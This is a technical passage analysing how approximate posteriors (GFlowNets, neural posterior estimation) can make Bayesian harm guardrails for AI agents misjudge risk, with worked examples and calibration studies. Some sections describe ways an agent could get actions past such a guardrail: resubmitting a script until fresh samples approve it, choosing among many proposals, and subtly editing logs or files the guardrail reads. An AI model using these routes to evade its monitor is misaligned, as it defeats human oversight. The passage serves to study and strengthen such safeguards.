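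Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues applied GFlowNet training to a language model in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024). The network can learn to generate the reasoning that links a question to an answer, using the language model's own probability for the whole text as the score. Both applications involve objects built from many discrete parts, as a guardrail's theories would be. But a balance loss does nothing extra to ensure accuracy on a graph or an argument with a small posterior, and a score from a language model carries over that model's mistakes.

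### What a small balance loss guarantees

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a limit on the error of a GFlowNet whose loss is small but not zero. For trajectory balance it is

KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q) ≤ c × √(K × average loss).

Each path has a forward probability and a probability it would have if someone drew a theory from the exact posterior and traced it back to the start. The sum of the absolute differences between these two probabilities, over all paths, is c, which is at most 2. K measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all paths, of a path's share of c to its share of the training samples.

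Suppose the network in the server example has one path to each theory and trains on its own paths, and the probability it gives the live-data theory has fallen from 0.02 to one in a million. The average loss is about 0.0001. But the path to that theory accounts for half of c and a millionth of the training samples, so K is 500,000. Since c is 0.04, the theorem limits the sum of the two divergences to 0.28 nats, and the true sum is about 0.20. Whoever trains the network can measure the loss, but would need the exact posterior to calculate c and K. If training never samples the path, K is infinite and the theorem gives no finite limit.

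Hu and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, this limit shrinks with the square root of the number of training steps, down to a floor set by the network's design. Halving the part above the floor takes about four times as many steps. They leave to future work whether real neural networks meet the conditions, including coverage. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) analyzes a different loss and finds that the number of samples a GFlowNet needs grows in proportion to the mismatch between the paths it trains on and the target.

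For a guardrail, a limit on the error of the worst path would be much more useful than a limit on the average error. If the two logarithms in the loss never differed by more than r on any path, q would give every theory a probability within a factor of e²ʳ of its exact posterior. If r were 0.1, that factor would be about 1.22, whether the theory's posterior was one in a billion or 98%. Lei and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that Hu and colleagues discuss, derive a guarantee from a uniform limit of this kind. But there are far too many paths to check, and those that training hasn't visited are the most likely to exceed the limit.

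### The amortization gap and the output family

Even a network trained on examples of every theory may fail to match the posterior. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer et al., 2018) divides this error into two parts. The approximation gap is the distance between the exact posterior and the best distribution in the network's output family (the set of distributions it can express). The amortization gap is the further loss of accuracy from using one network for all inputs instead of optimizing the distribution for each one.

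Ko and Domke's network, for instance, always outputs a bell curve (a Gaussian). Suppose the number of customer records that a script will delete is probably close to zero, but has a 2% chance of being about a million. The bell curve with the lowest forward KL has a mean of about 20,000 and a standard deviation of about 140,000. Under this curve, the chance of losing 900,000 records or more is below one in a billion. A single bell curve can't represent both possibilities, even though forward KL favors coverage. The network would need a richer output family or a correction at run time, and more simulated pairs wouldn't help.

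GFlowNets can have a similar limit. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) builds on 2025 work by Silva and colleagues about when GFlowNets learn the right distribution. It gives an example of a partial graph that can grow into either of two finished graphs. A common type of graph network can't distinguish the two possible additions, so it gives both finished graphs the same probability whatever their scores. A posterior of 0.98 and 0.02 would come out as 0.5 and 0.5. This causes false alarms if the dangerous theory should have 0.02, and takes away nearly half its weight if it should have 0.98. Letting the policy depend on the whole path taken so far allowed the network to fit any split between the two graphs.

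The size of the amortization gap is less clear. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) reports that Cremer and colleagues found both gaps significant, while *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) attributes most of the shortfall to amortization. The second paper also argues that an overly flexible network can fit its training inputs closely but do worse on new ones, so using a bigger network won't necessarily reduce the gap.

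A guardrail's sampler would face a new input with every observation, because the dataset D keeps growing. A GFlowNet trained for one fixed D doesn't have to generalize across datasets, but its posterior is out of date as soon as new data arrive.

### Searching for neglected theories

GFlowNet training commonly mixes random steps with steps chosen by the network, so that every path has some chance of being sampled, but that chance can be negligible. Suppose reaching a theory takes ten steps, each requiring one specific option out of 20, and training picks an option at random one time in ten. If the network no longer picks the required options, training will follow a given path to the theory about once in 10²³ attempts.

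In *Avoid What You Know* (2026), Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues tested a sampler on a target shaped like two rings. With random steps, it put most of its probability on one ring and too little on the more distant one. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing loop in which rare visits to a region lead to small corrections, which keep the visits rare. Its remedy is to train samplers in sequence and shift probability towards the regions that earlier ones neglected.

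Other remedies change the loss. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) describes a "zero-avoiding" replacement for the squared log ratio, designed to encourage exploration, and a generalization of it called f-trajectory balance. Such a loss can penalize omissions more heavily on the paths sampled during training, but it still isn't computed on any other paths. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) makes the balance between exploration and exploitation adjustable and reports finding more high-scoring regions on several benchmarks.

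A third group of methods trains a second network to guide the main one. Adaptive Teacher (2025) uses this second network, the "teacher", to direct training towards objects on which the main network has a large loss, with extra weight on objects that the main network generates too rarely. This extra weight is close to what a guardrail needs. However, the teacher also favors objects with high scores, which puts a theory with a posterior of one in a million at a disadvantage. A sibling GFlowNet (2025) instead combines the score with a bonus for novelty.

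Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), a method from Dall'Antonia and colleagues, targets omissions most directly. ACE multiplies the main network's probability for a theory by the network's estimate of Z to get an implied score, and treats the theory as neglected if that score is below a chosen fraction of the true one. A second GFlowNet learns to generate only neglected theories, in proportion to a power of their true scores, and the main network trains on samples from both. In a search through about 10¹³ short peptides, ACE found roughly ten times as many likely antimicrobials as competing methods.

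ACE would still miss some errors that matter to a guardrail. With the fraction of 0.2 used in the peptide test, a theory at a quarter of its proper weight wouldn't count as neglected. The second network favors high scores, so it could miss a dangerous theory with a small posterior among all the larger omissions and the vast number of equally improbable theories that don't matter. It also explores with random steps, so it may never reach an isolated theory.

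The benchmarks don't show whether any of these methods controls error on low-probability theories. Many count how many high-scoring objects a sampler finds. Others measure the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between q and p. Dropping a theory with a posterior probability of one in a million changes that distance by one millionth.

Better exploration also takes a lot of compute and doesn't always work. *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) calls GFlowNets "often notoriously difficult to train" and says exploration strategies can require many network evaluations per sample. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, adding sequential Monte Carlo without replay made coverage worse, raising the EUBO from 8.3 to 41.5.

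A guardrail could instead train a sampler on a score that includes harm. In the server example, multiplying each theory's posterior by its harm probability would raise the live-data theory's share from 2% to 90%, so the sampler would have to generate it most of the time. Bengio and colleagues suggest finding a cautious theory at run time in a related way, by sampling at a lower "temperature" so that high-scoring theories dominate. The harm-weighted score would depend on the proposed action, so the network would have to amortize over actions as well as data. Training would also still have to reach the dangerous theory at least once before the higher score could have any effect.

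## How errors in the posterior become wrong decisions

Suppose a trained sampler gives the three theories about the cleanup script probabilities of 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01, while the exact posterior gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The sampler moves one percentage point from the live-data theory to the temporary-files theory, so the total variation distance between q and p is 0.01. With C at 0.01, this error makes two of the four rules approve a script that they reject under the exact posterior.

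| Rule | Estimate from p | Estimate from q | Decision with q | Accepts once q gives the live-data theory less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive average | 0.0133 | 0.0073 | Accept | 0.0145 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.015 | 0.6 | 0.005 | Accept | 0.015 |
| Largest product | 0.6 | 0.6 | Reject | 0.0015 |
| Weak bound | 0.72 | 0.36 | Reject | Never accepts |

(The last column assumes that the other two theories share the lost weight in proportion to their exact posteriors.)

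The average nearly halves because the live-data theory contributed most of it. The plausible-set estimate falls by a factor of 120 because the theory's share is now below α, which removes it from the set. The largest-product rule still picks the live-data theory, whose harm probability is 600 times that of the temporary-files theory. The rule would switch to the temporary-files theory only if the live-data theory were more than 600 times less probable, and it is 45 times less probable under the exact posterior and 91 times under q. The weak bound still rejects the script, but only because it would do so whatever probability q gave the live-data theory.

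### Averages shift and sets jump

An error in q moves weight from some theories to others, and the total weight moved is the total variation distance. Moving one unit of weight changes the average by the difference between the two theories' harm probabilities, which is at most one. So the average is never wrong by more than the total variation distance. In the example, 0.01 of weight moves from a theory with a harm probability of 0.6 to one with 0.001. This lowers the average by 0.01 × 0.599, or about 0.006, which is the whole gap in the table.

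A designer who knew that the distance was at most ε could use ε as the safety margin. But even the distance of 0.01 in this example is as large as C, so a guardrail with that margin could not accept anything.

The error in the plausible-set estimate has no comparable limit. If the live-data theory's exact posterior were 0.0150001, underestimating it by 0.0000002 would remove the theory from the set and cut the estimate from 0.6 to 0.005. Better training makes such removals rarer but doesn't make the drop any smaller. This may be part of why Bengio and colleagues consider the plausible set so much harder to approximate than the posterior.

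Lowering α can repair the guarantee if the error has a known limit of the right kind. Suppose q never gives the true theory less than 1/k of its exact posterior. The floor from Proposition 4.2 then carries over to q, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

q(τ* | D) ≥ p(τ* | D) / k ≥ δ × P(τ*) / k.

Any α below the right-hand side keeps τ* in the plausible set that q defines. In the server example k is 2, so α must be below 0.0083 instead of 0.0167. At α = 0.008, the live-data theory is back in the set, and the guardrail rejects the script.

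A limit on total variation distance is much less useful here. It guarantees only that q(τ* | D) is at least δ × P(τ*) minus the distance, which is uninformative unless the distance is smaller than the floor, δ × P(τ*). The floor is about 0.0167 for the server, but only 0.00005 for the exploding bandit and far lower for a theory of realistic length.

So the plausible-set rule needs q to be close to the true posterior in ratio. For safety, q only has to avoid giving τ* too little weight, since too much weight keeps it in the set. Nobody knows which theory is τ*, so in practice this has to hold for every theory that might be true and every dataset the system encounters. A uniform limit on the trajectory-balance loss would guarantee this, if anyone could establish it. The rule would then need a smaller α, which would make it more overcautious.

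### Drawing too few theories

A GFlowNet produces samples, so a guardrail may evaluate only the theories it draws. The chance that n independent draws all miss a theory with probability m is (1 − m)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵐ. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, a 95% chance of drawing the theory at least once requires about 3/m draws. For the live-data theory, that is about 150 draws from the exact posterior or 300 from q.

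In the bandit, a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.05/1,024. Finding a theory with so little mass takes roughly 61,000 draws, although a computer could simply score all 1,024 theories. The same problem arises with any N equally probable theories. The floor is δ/N, so the rule requires 3N/δ draws, which is 60N when δ is 0.05. Sampling saves work only when the evidence leaves the true theory's probability well above its floor. It usually will, but the guarantee is meant for the cases where it doesn't.

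A guardrail that can compute the theory's weight from its prior and likelihood needs to draw the theory only once. One that just averages the harm probabilities of its draws needs to draw it many more times. In the server example, suppose the draws come from the exact posterior, so the network makes no error. With 100 draws, the average falls below C whenever the live-data theory appears fewer than twice, which happens 40% of the time. With 1,000 draws, the average still falls below C about 10% of the time.

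This also creates a loophole. If the guardrail makes 100 fresh draws for every check, an agent that submits the same script five times has a 92% chance of getting it approved at least once. Either reusing the same draws until new data arrive or storing and enforcing past refusals would close the loophole.

In the 2026 paper on the Predictor, the averages are over "a small set" of explanatory statements, which the Explainer selects to suit the query rather than drawing them blindly from a posterior. A good Explainer could include the possibility of live data every time someone asks about a deletion script, and a handful of statements might then be enough. But the estimate now also depends on the Explainer's selection. If it never proposes that the script follows links into the live database, the average omits that danger, except where the Predictor's other answers already reflect it.

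### A margin around the threshold

LawZero's answer to approximation error is a margin. Assumption 4.13 in the 2026 paper considers the distribution of queries that arise in deployment and a Predictor that has had an amount of training t. It says that there is a sequence of error limits δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that the share of queries on which the Predictor is off by more than δ_t also shrinks to zero. (This δ_t plays the role of the safety margin ε and has nothing to do with the δ in the harm bounds.)

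According to Claim 4.18, a guardrail can use the Predictor's estimate with a threshold of C − δ_t wherever the error is at most δ_t. More generally, the Predictor's estimate is enough to show that an exact posterior probability lies in some interval if the estimate is inside that interval and at least δ_t from both ends.

Bengio and colleagues also define a weaker property, epistemic caution. For a chosen ρ, the Predictor fails on a query if its answer is within ρ/2 of zero or one while the exact posterior is more than ρ away from that same end. They prove in Proposition 4.14 that such failures become vanishingly rare with training. But they already assume that errors larger than ρ/2 become rare (Assumption 4.13), and the proof adds only that every failure requires such an error.

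The definition of epistemic caution also ignores any underestimate by less than a factor of two. For a guardrail with C = 0.01, ρ would be set to 0.02, so a failure is a query on which the Predictor's answer is below 0.01 and the exact posterior is above 0.02. A Predictor that gave the two averages from the server example, 0.0073 instead of 0.0133, would approve the script, and no choice of ρ would count this as a failure. A designer could allow for such errors by halving the guardrail's threshold to 0.005, which would make it reject the script.

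The margin is harder to apply to the guardrail that the 2026 paper defines, which measures how much an action raises the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer. Suppose the true risk is one in a million if the system abstains and one in 10,000 if it answers. The log-odds should rise by about 4.6. If the Predictor estimates both risks at one in 10,000, the rise is zero and the guardrail allows the answer. The Predictor's only error is to overestimate the risk of abstaining, by less than 0.0001. A margin for this guardrail would have to limit errors in log-odds, or equivalently in the ratio of estimated to true odds, which at very low probabilities is far stricter than limiting the difference between estimated and true probabilities.

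Small errors can also add up. The paper suggests dividing its limit for the whole deployment among the individual releases, as a risk budget. If the changes in log-odds add, a Predictor that underestimates each one by 0.01 will have a total that is 10 too low after a thousand releases, and so will underestimate the odds of harm by a factor of about 22,000.

### Who supplies δ_t?

Assumption 4.13 is that suitable limits exist. It doesn't give the value of δ_t for a particular network at a particular time, which a guardrail needs. The paper describes the limit as "controlled by compute", which is reasonable as a description of the trend but doesn't help an engineer decide whether to subtract 0.001 or 0.1.

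Measuring δ_t directly requires comparing the Predictor with the exact posterior on a sample of queries, but nobody can compute the exact posterior for the queries that matter. The average training loss is not a substitute, because it can be low even when the network gives too little weight to the theories that predict harm.

Claim 4.18 hints at another approach. The statement "The exact posterior probability of data loss is below 0.01" is either true or false, given the prior and the data, so one can ask the Predictor how probable it is. A Predictor short of computing power should give a middling probability, which would indicate that the guardrail needs a wide margin. This could catch errors that the network has some evidence of. But if training has left out the live-data theory altogether, the network will probably be confident about this second question too.

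The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers can measure errors on problems small enough to solve exactly and hope that errors on larger problems are similar, or they can run extra computation on individual queries to see whether the answer changes. Either method can show that a proposed δ_t is too small, but it can't easily show that δ_t is large enough for queries nobody has tried.

Measuring the error on typical queries also wouldn't show that the posterior is reliable enough, because the guarantee covers the distribution of queries as a whole and the Predictor can still be overconfident on rare ones. Bengio and colleagues compare these cases to well-established scientific theories that fail when an experiment reaches untested conditions. The comparison fits a Predictor whose users gain nothing from its mistakes, whereas an agent that wants its actions approved could benefit from them.

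The assumption also treats the distribution of queries as fixed while training continues. An agent that adapts to each new version of the guardrail changes that distribution, so the share of bad queries may not shrink even if the network improves on every query the designers check. The 2026 paper puts adversarial queries outside its scope, but it argues that the design should resist prompt injection to some extent, because untrusted text enters as a record that somebody wrote it and never as an instruction. That protects against an agent that tells the guardrail to approve an action, but not obviously against one that proposes actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

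### An agent that picks among its proposals

An action that should be blocked can pass the guardrail even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive it. Suppose an action has a true harm probability of 0.1, the threshold C is 0.01, and the guardrail's estimate, in log-odds, equals the truth plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The action passes only if the noise lowers the estimate by at least 2.4 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.008, so the guardrail stops more than 99% of such actions.

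If the agent has 100 such actions to propose and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 56%.

| Independent proposals, each with true harm 0.1 | Chance that at least one passes at C = 0.01 | Cut-off that would hold this chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.011 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 56% | 0.0027 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 0.0004 |

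An ordinary audit could miss this. Suppose the agent is considering 1,000 actions, of which 900 have a true harm probability of 0.001 and 100 have one of 0.1. The guardrail approves about 891 of the safer actions and, on average, fewer than one of the dangerous ones. An auditor who examined a sample of approved actions would conclude that the guardrail worked very well. But if the dangerous actions have the highest rewards, as the most explosive arms do in the bandit, an agent that takes the approved action with the highest reward will take a dangerous one 56% of the time.

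The last column of the table is fairly encouraging, because a cut-off 25 times stricter than C is enough against a million proposals. This cut-off also rejects about four-fifths of the actions with a true risk of 0.001, but a designer might well accept that when the potential harm is catastrophic.

However, this assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A network that fails to represent a hazard can be wrong by any amount. If it estimates practically zero risk for one dangerous action in 1,000, then at any usable cut-off, 100 independent proposals of dangerous actions have a 10% chance of including one that it misses, and 1,000 proposals have a 63% chance.

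Errors on similar actions tend to be similar, so 100 rewordings of one plan give the agent far fewer than 100 independent chances to find an action whose risk the posterior underestimates. But an agent that finds one such action can keep using it.

A Predictor that answers each harm query directly can make a different error on each one, so a persistent agent can search for an action that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. A guardrail that checks every theory in a plausible set is less exposed to this kind of search, because the set doesn't depend on the action under review. But if q has dropped τ*, every action that is dangerous only under τ* looks safe, and the agent doesn't have to search at all. Which guardrail is worse depends on how often each fails, and nobody has measured that for either.

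### Small changes to the input

An agent may be able to do better than trying proposals at random. Neural networks that classify images can change their answers when someone alters the input in a way people barely notice. *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference* (Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke, 2023) tests whether networks trained by neural posterior estimation have the same weakness.

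They used the network's gradients to search for the small change to an observation that would move the posterior the most, measured by the KL divergence between the posteriors before and after the change. For comparison, they also made random changes of the same size. Each network had learned from 100,000 simulations, and the test covered 10,000 new observations per task.

The targeted changes did more damage than the random ones on every task, and several orders of magnitude more on all but a simple linear one. As the changes grew, the posteriors became overconfident around the wrong parameters. In one example, a model neuron had fired once, but after a barely visible change to the voltage recording, the network favored parameters under which the neuron would fire twice.

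A small change to the data should also change the exact posterior slightly, so part of the shift in the network's posterior could be correct. To check this, Gloeckler and colleagues simulated new data from the altered posteriors and found that it matched neither the original observation nor the altered one. For some tasks they also estimated the true posterior by MCMC, which confirmed that the network's posterior for the altered data was a poor approximation.

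Attacks on different networks trained for the same task mostly looked different from one another, which suggests that the fault lay mostly in quirks of each network. In an epidemic task, however, the altered data did show something the simulator couldn't produce, a late rise in infections after they had nearly died out. More flexible networks were not necessarily less robust, and combining several networks into an ensemble barely helped.

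The results also hold on a more realistic problem, a simulator of a small circuit of crab neurons with 31 unknown parameters. The researchers ran eight million simulations for this problem.

These results are worrying for a guardrail because its observations could include logs, files and messages that the agent can edit. However, they don't transfer directly, because the attackers had full access to the network, while an agent might see only which actions the guardrail allows. The attackers also tried to move the posterior as far as possible in any direction, but an agent would have to move it towards theories that predict no harm. Nobody seems to have tested an attack of this kind on a harm estimator built from an amortized posterior.

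Gloeckler and colleagues also propose a defense, a training penalty on posteriors that change quickly with the data. It made the attacks much less effective, but training took about four times as long and the posteriors were less accurate on unaltered data. They were also often too broad, so they tended to include the true parameters even after strong attacks. This breadth suits the plausible-set rule, which then keeps more theories, but it can make an average less cautious. If the evidence strongly favors a dangerous theory, a broader posterior shifts weight to harmless ones and lowers the estimated risk.

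Later work disputes how much robustness has to reduce accuracy. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) presents a training method that is supposed to avoid this trade-off, though it addresses the gap between simulated and real data rather than deliberate attacks.

Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* that earlier robust methods for amortized inference, including the 2023 defense, lacked formal guarantees. They show that a conventional neural method can give badly wrong results when 10% of the observations are outliers on one side. Their method learns a model of the simulator and then gives extreme observations less weight, and they prove that outliers have only a limited effect on the result.

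This is progress, but the guarantee covers only outliers, such as readings from a faulty instrument. It doesn't cover an attack that changes every observation slightly, because such an attack produces no outliers. The method also replaces Bayes' rule with a modified update, so the harm bounds, whose proofs rely on Bayes' rule, wouldn't apply without new arguments. Discounting extreme observations is also especially risky for a guardrail, because the only report of a serious accident may look like an outlier.

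Evidence from Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible settings of a network's weights, suggests that more accurate inference would not eliminate these errors. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that this averaging can add robustness, but its theoretical guarantee holds only for infinitely large networks and does not cover approximations that need less computation. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) then broke these networks with fairly unsophisticated attacks. The attacks worked even on networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that follows the posterior much more closely than the usual approximations. They also evaded detection methods that use the network's own uncertainty to identify altered inputs.

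Feng and colleagues show that even very carefully computed uncertainty can still miss an attack, which counts against relying on a Predictor's own uncertainty estimates to set the margin when an agent chooses the queries. They don't show that an attacker could fool an exact posterior over theories that include τ*, because their posteriors are over the weights of an image classifier, and there may be no setting of those weights that correctly describes how the images arise.

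## How well calibrated learned posteriors are on test problems

Testers can check whether a network's stated uncertainty is right on average even when nobody can compute the exact posterior, because a simulator can generate any number of observations from known parameters. Most of the evidence comes from the sciences, where a theory is a choice of values for a few parameters, such as an infection rate, in a simulator that researchers assume is correct.

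### Two tests of calibration

Expected coverage measures how often the regions that q marks out contain the truth. For 95% regions, the test has four steps:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior and simulate an observation from it.
2. Feed the observation to the network to get q.
3. Build the smallest region that holds 95% of q, adding parameter values from the most probable downwards.
4. Record whether the region contains the parameter from step 1.

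Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the region contains the truth. For 95% regions, coverage of only 88% means q is overconfident, while coverage of 98% means it is underconfident, or "conservative".

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) needs only samples from q. The tester again draws a parameter and simulates an observation, then draws perhaps 100 samples from q and counts how many are smaller than the true parameter. If q is exact, the true parameter is one more draw from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If q is overconfident, its samples are too close together, so the true parameter falls outside their range too often, and counts near 0 and 100 are too common.

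With several parameters, the tester first reduces each set of values to a single number. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) shows that if this number is their probability density under q, SBC amounts to a coverage test at every level at once.

Delaunoy's doctoral thesis includes a small example in which the task is to infer the strength of gravity and a feather's drag coefficient from how long the feather takes to fall from three heights. Delaunoy trained four estimators on the same 10,000 simulations and ran simulation-based calibration (SBC) on each with 1,000 new simulations.

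| Estimator | What the network learns | p-value in SBC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural posterior estimation | The posterior | 0.00003 |
| Neural ratio estimation | The ratio of posterior to prior | 0.22 |
| Neural likelihood estimation | The likelihood | 0.009 |
| Neural posterior score estimation | How to turn noise into posterior samples | 0.009 |

The p-value is the chance that an exact posterior would produce counts at least this uneven. A small p-value is strong evidence of an error but does not measure the error's size. Neural ratio estimation passed at the 1% level, and the other three estimators failed. Neural posterior estimation failed most clearly, but it gave the true parameters a higher average log density than neural ratio estimation did (1.55 against 0.90), so it was closer to the exact posterior by forward KL divergence.

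### What an average can hide

An estimator that ignores the observations and returns the prior passes both tests. The tester draws the true parameters from the prior, so the prior's 95% region contains 95% of them. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends also measuring how much information q adds to the prior.

In practice, a network can easily be well calibrated while learning little from the data. In *From Mice to Trains*, Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues (2026) trained networks to infer the parameters behind simulated graphs, such as the probability of a link between two points. In a test with 30 points, a graph convolutional network appeared to have learned mainly the prior, but a representative run still passed SBC. In a simulation of gut microbes spreading among 30 mice, the same type of network was the best calibrated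 of four for the rate of exchange, but the correlation between its central estimates and the true rates never exceeded 0.37.

The Set Transformer recovered the parameters best but failed calibration in several settings. Jedhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy makes good calibration harder to achieve. When a posterior is narrow, a small shift is enough to leave the true value outside it.

Both tests also average over observations, so a network can pass them while being poorly calibrated on rare cases. Suppose 99% of test observations are routine and 1% come from a failing machine. If the 95% regions contain the truth 95.5% of the time in routine cases and 45% of the time when the machine is failing, the overall coverage is still 95.0%.

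Local tests check for such failures by measuring calibration at or near a particular observation. The direct method keeps only the test simulations that resemble that observation. If one in 10,000 does, getting 300 usable simulations requires running three million. The slowest simulator that Hermans and colleagues used takes about 39 seconds per run, so a single processor core would need nearly four years to run them all.

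Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish samples of q from true parameters, given the observation. If it can tell them apart for some kind of observation, q is wrong there. This takes fewer simulations, but the tester has to train further classifiers on data where the two groups don't differ, to learn how much apparent success is due to chance. Like q, the classifier is a network trained on the same mix of observations, so it may be least reliable on the rare ones.

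Local tests take less computation when the model is trained on a smaller range of parameters. Delaunoy describes "truncated" methods that restrict the prior to values plausible for one observation and train only there. Testers can then draw simulations from the same restricted range. A guardrail could use these methods for a few recurring situations, but not for every new request.

### The trust-crisis study

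Hermans and colleagues used months of computation to measure the coverage of common methods on seven problems, each with at most three parameters to infer. One was an artificial problem about the positions of four points. The other six simulated particle collisions, an infection spreading over a grid, a queue, predators and prey, gravitational waves from merging black holes, and streams of stars disturbed by dark matter.

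The comparison covered two amortized methods, neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation. The other methods start again for each observation. They included sequential versions of both amortized methods, which simulate in rounds and concentrate each round on the parameters that looked most plausible after the previous round. They also included a sequential method that learns the likelihood and two forms of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which keeps the parameters whose simulations look most like the observation.

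Each method had between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations to learn from. For the amortized methods, the researchers trained five networks at each budget and tested them on at least 5,000 new observations, usually 100,000. The other methods need a new run for every test, so the researchers tested them on only 300 observations. With 300 tests, chance alone can move a measured coverage of 95% by 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Even with fewer tests, evaluating a non-amortized method took about 2,800 processor-days, compared with 200 for an amortized one.

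Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations and with the non-amortized methods, although those are designed to make good use of a small number of simulations. Running many simulations didn't guarantee good coverage.

The sequential methods may fail because later rounds run few simulations for parameters that an early round wrongly ruled out, which leaves little data to correct the mistake. GFlowNet training has a similar problem when the network stops generating a theory. ABC was sometimes overconfident because it accepts simulations that only roughly match the data, which can shift the posterior as well as widen it.

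Hermans and colleagues conclude that amortized methods are preferable for sensitive applications, mainly because people can test them. A coverage test of an amortized network checks the same network that will handle new observations. For a sequential method, the test checks only the training procedure, and the next run could still go wrong. Amortization is usually justified by speed, but this testability is also an important reason to use it for guardrails.

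Testing also lets users relabel a network's regions. If the 97% regions contain the truth 95% of the time, users can report them as 95% regions. This corrects only the average coverage and leaves the learned posterior q unchanged, so a guardrail that averages harm over q would get the same estimate as before.

### Ensembles

Averaging the posteriors of several networks is an easy way to reduce overconfidence. In the 2021 study, ensembles of five networks trained separately on the same simulations consistently had higher coverage than the average for single networks, and larger ensembles did even better in an additional test. However, some ensembles remained overconfident. Giving each network a different random resample of the simulations was less reliable, possibly because each network was trained on fewer distinct examples.

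An ensemble of five networks is useful for a guardrail because it always gives a theory at least one-fifth of the weight that any single member gives it. In the server example from earlier sections, suppose one network gives the live-data theory its exact posterior of 2% and the other four give it practically nothing. The ensemble then gives it 0.4%. The plausible-set rule can allow for a fivefold underestimate by lowering α from just below 0.0167 to just below 0.0033. This keeps the theory in the set, so the guardrail rejects the script. A guardrail that averages harm would put the risk at about 0.4% and approve the script at a threshold of 1%.

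This protection works only if at least one member of the ensemble represents the danger. Five networks with the same design, trained on the same simulations, could all miss it.

Bayesian neural networks extend this averaging. Delaunoy designed a version for simulators that take a great deal of computation to run. With no training data, its posterior is close to the prior, and it moves away from the prior as simulations are added. This version was less overconfident than similar methods that used ordinary networks.

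### Balanced training and its cost

Balanced training changes the loss to make a single network less likely to be overconfident, rather than averaging several networks. Delaunoy and colleagues introduced it for neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier on pairs of a parameter and an observation. In half the pairs the parameter generated the observation, and in the other half the pairing is random. The classifier outputs d, the probability that the pair is genuine. The ratio d/(1 − d) estimates how many times more probable the observation makes that parameter.

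In the lamp example, a week of flickering raises the probability of damaged wiring from 2% to about 7%, a ratio of 3.6, so the correct d is 0.78.

A classifier is balanced if its average d on genuine pairs and its average d on random pairs add up to one. A perfect classifier is balanced. One that averages 0.9 on genuine pairs and 0.3 on random pairs has a sum of 1.2, so it labels too many pairs genuine. Training adds a penalty of λ times the square of the excess over one, which in this example is 4 at the recommended λ of 100.

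Delaunoy proves that balanced classifiers are, on average, less confident than the perfect classifier. The proof doesn't guarantee this for any single observation, and it doesn't guarantee coverage.

In tests on six of the seven problems from the trust-crisis study, excluding the star streams, ordinary ratio estimation was often overconfident, especially with few simulations. The balanced version was conservative on all six problems at every simulation budget.

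Balanced posteriors were wider and gave the true parameters a lower average log density, though this gap shrank as the number of simulations grew. With 1,024 simulations of the particle collisions, coverage became adequate at a λ of about 25. At a λ of about 1,000 or more, the network started to return the prior, which is perfectly balanced but uninformative.

Delaunoy and colleagues later extended the method to neural posterior estimation and another form of ratio estimation. It usually made these conservative too, but every method they tried, balanced or not, was overconfident on Two Moons, a problem whose posterior consists of two separate crescents. This is worrying for guardrails because their posteriors would often be divided between very different explanations.

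The thesis reports that many applied papers had started to include coverage tests by 2024, but that when the tests showed overconfidence, most researchers didn't change their methods to correct it.

### Diffusion and flow matching

Some newer estimators use the techniques behind image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a sample from the posterior remains. It works well with many parameters, which would help a guardrail, but estimating the probability density of a given parameter value takes many passes through the network.

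This makes diffusion models harder to check, because the usual coverage test needs the density to build its regions. The balance penalty also needs the density, and Delaunoy leaves a version that uses only samples to future work. SBC still works because it needs only samples, and it rejected the diffusion model in the feather example. TARP, a newer test, also needs only samples. It compares how far the true parameter and the samples lie from a random reference point, and with unlimited tests, only an exact posterior can pass.

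Flow matching trains a network to move random noise smoothly towards posterior samples. Jedhoff and colleagues report that it performed comparably to the older type of network they mainly used. In tests on a simulation based on a real population of 177 mice, it recovered the one unknown parameter very accurately but tended to overestimate it slightly. They note that this bias may be visible only because the overall fit is so good. There is therefore little reason to expect newer estimators to be well calibrated without testing.

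### Comparing GFlowNets with exact posteriors

On very small problems, a tester can compute the exact posterior and compare q with it directly. For causal graphs with five variables, a computer can score all 29,281 graphs without loops and divide each score by the total. This quickly becomes impractical as variables are added, because six allow about 3.8 million graphs and seven about 1.1 billion.

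The comparison can still miss dangerous errors if it uses the wrong summary, such as the probability that each arrow is present. Suppose the exact posterior gives 2% to a graph with two particular arrows and 98% to a graph with neither. A sampler could instead give 2% to each of two graphs with only one of the arrows, and 96% to the graph with neither. It would have the correct probability for every arrow, but if harm requires both arrows, it would estimate the risk as zero.

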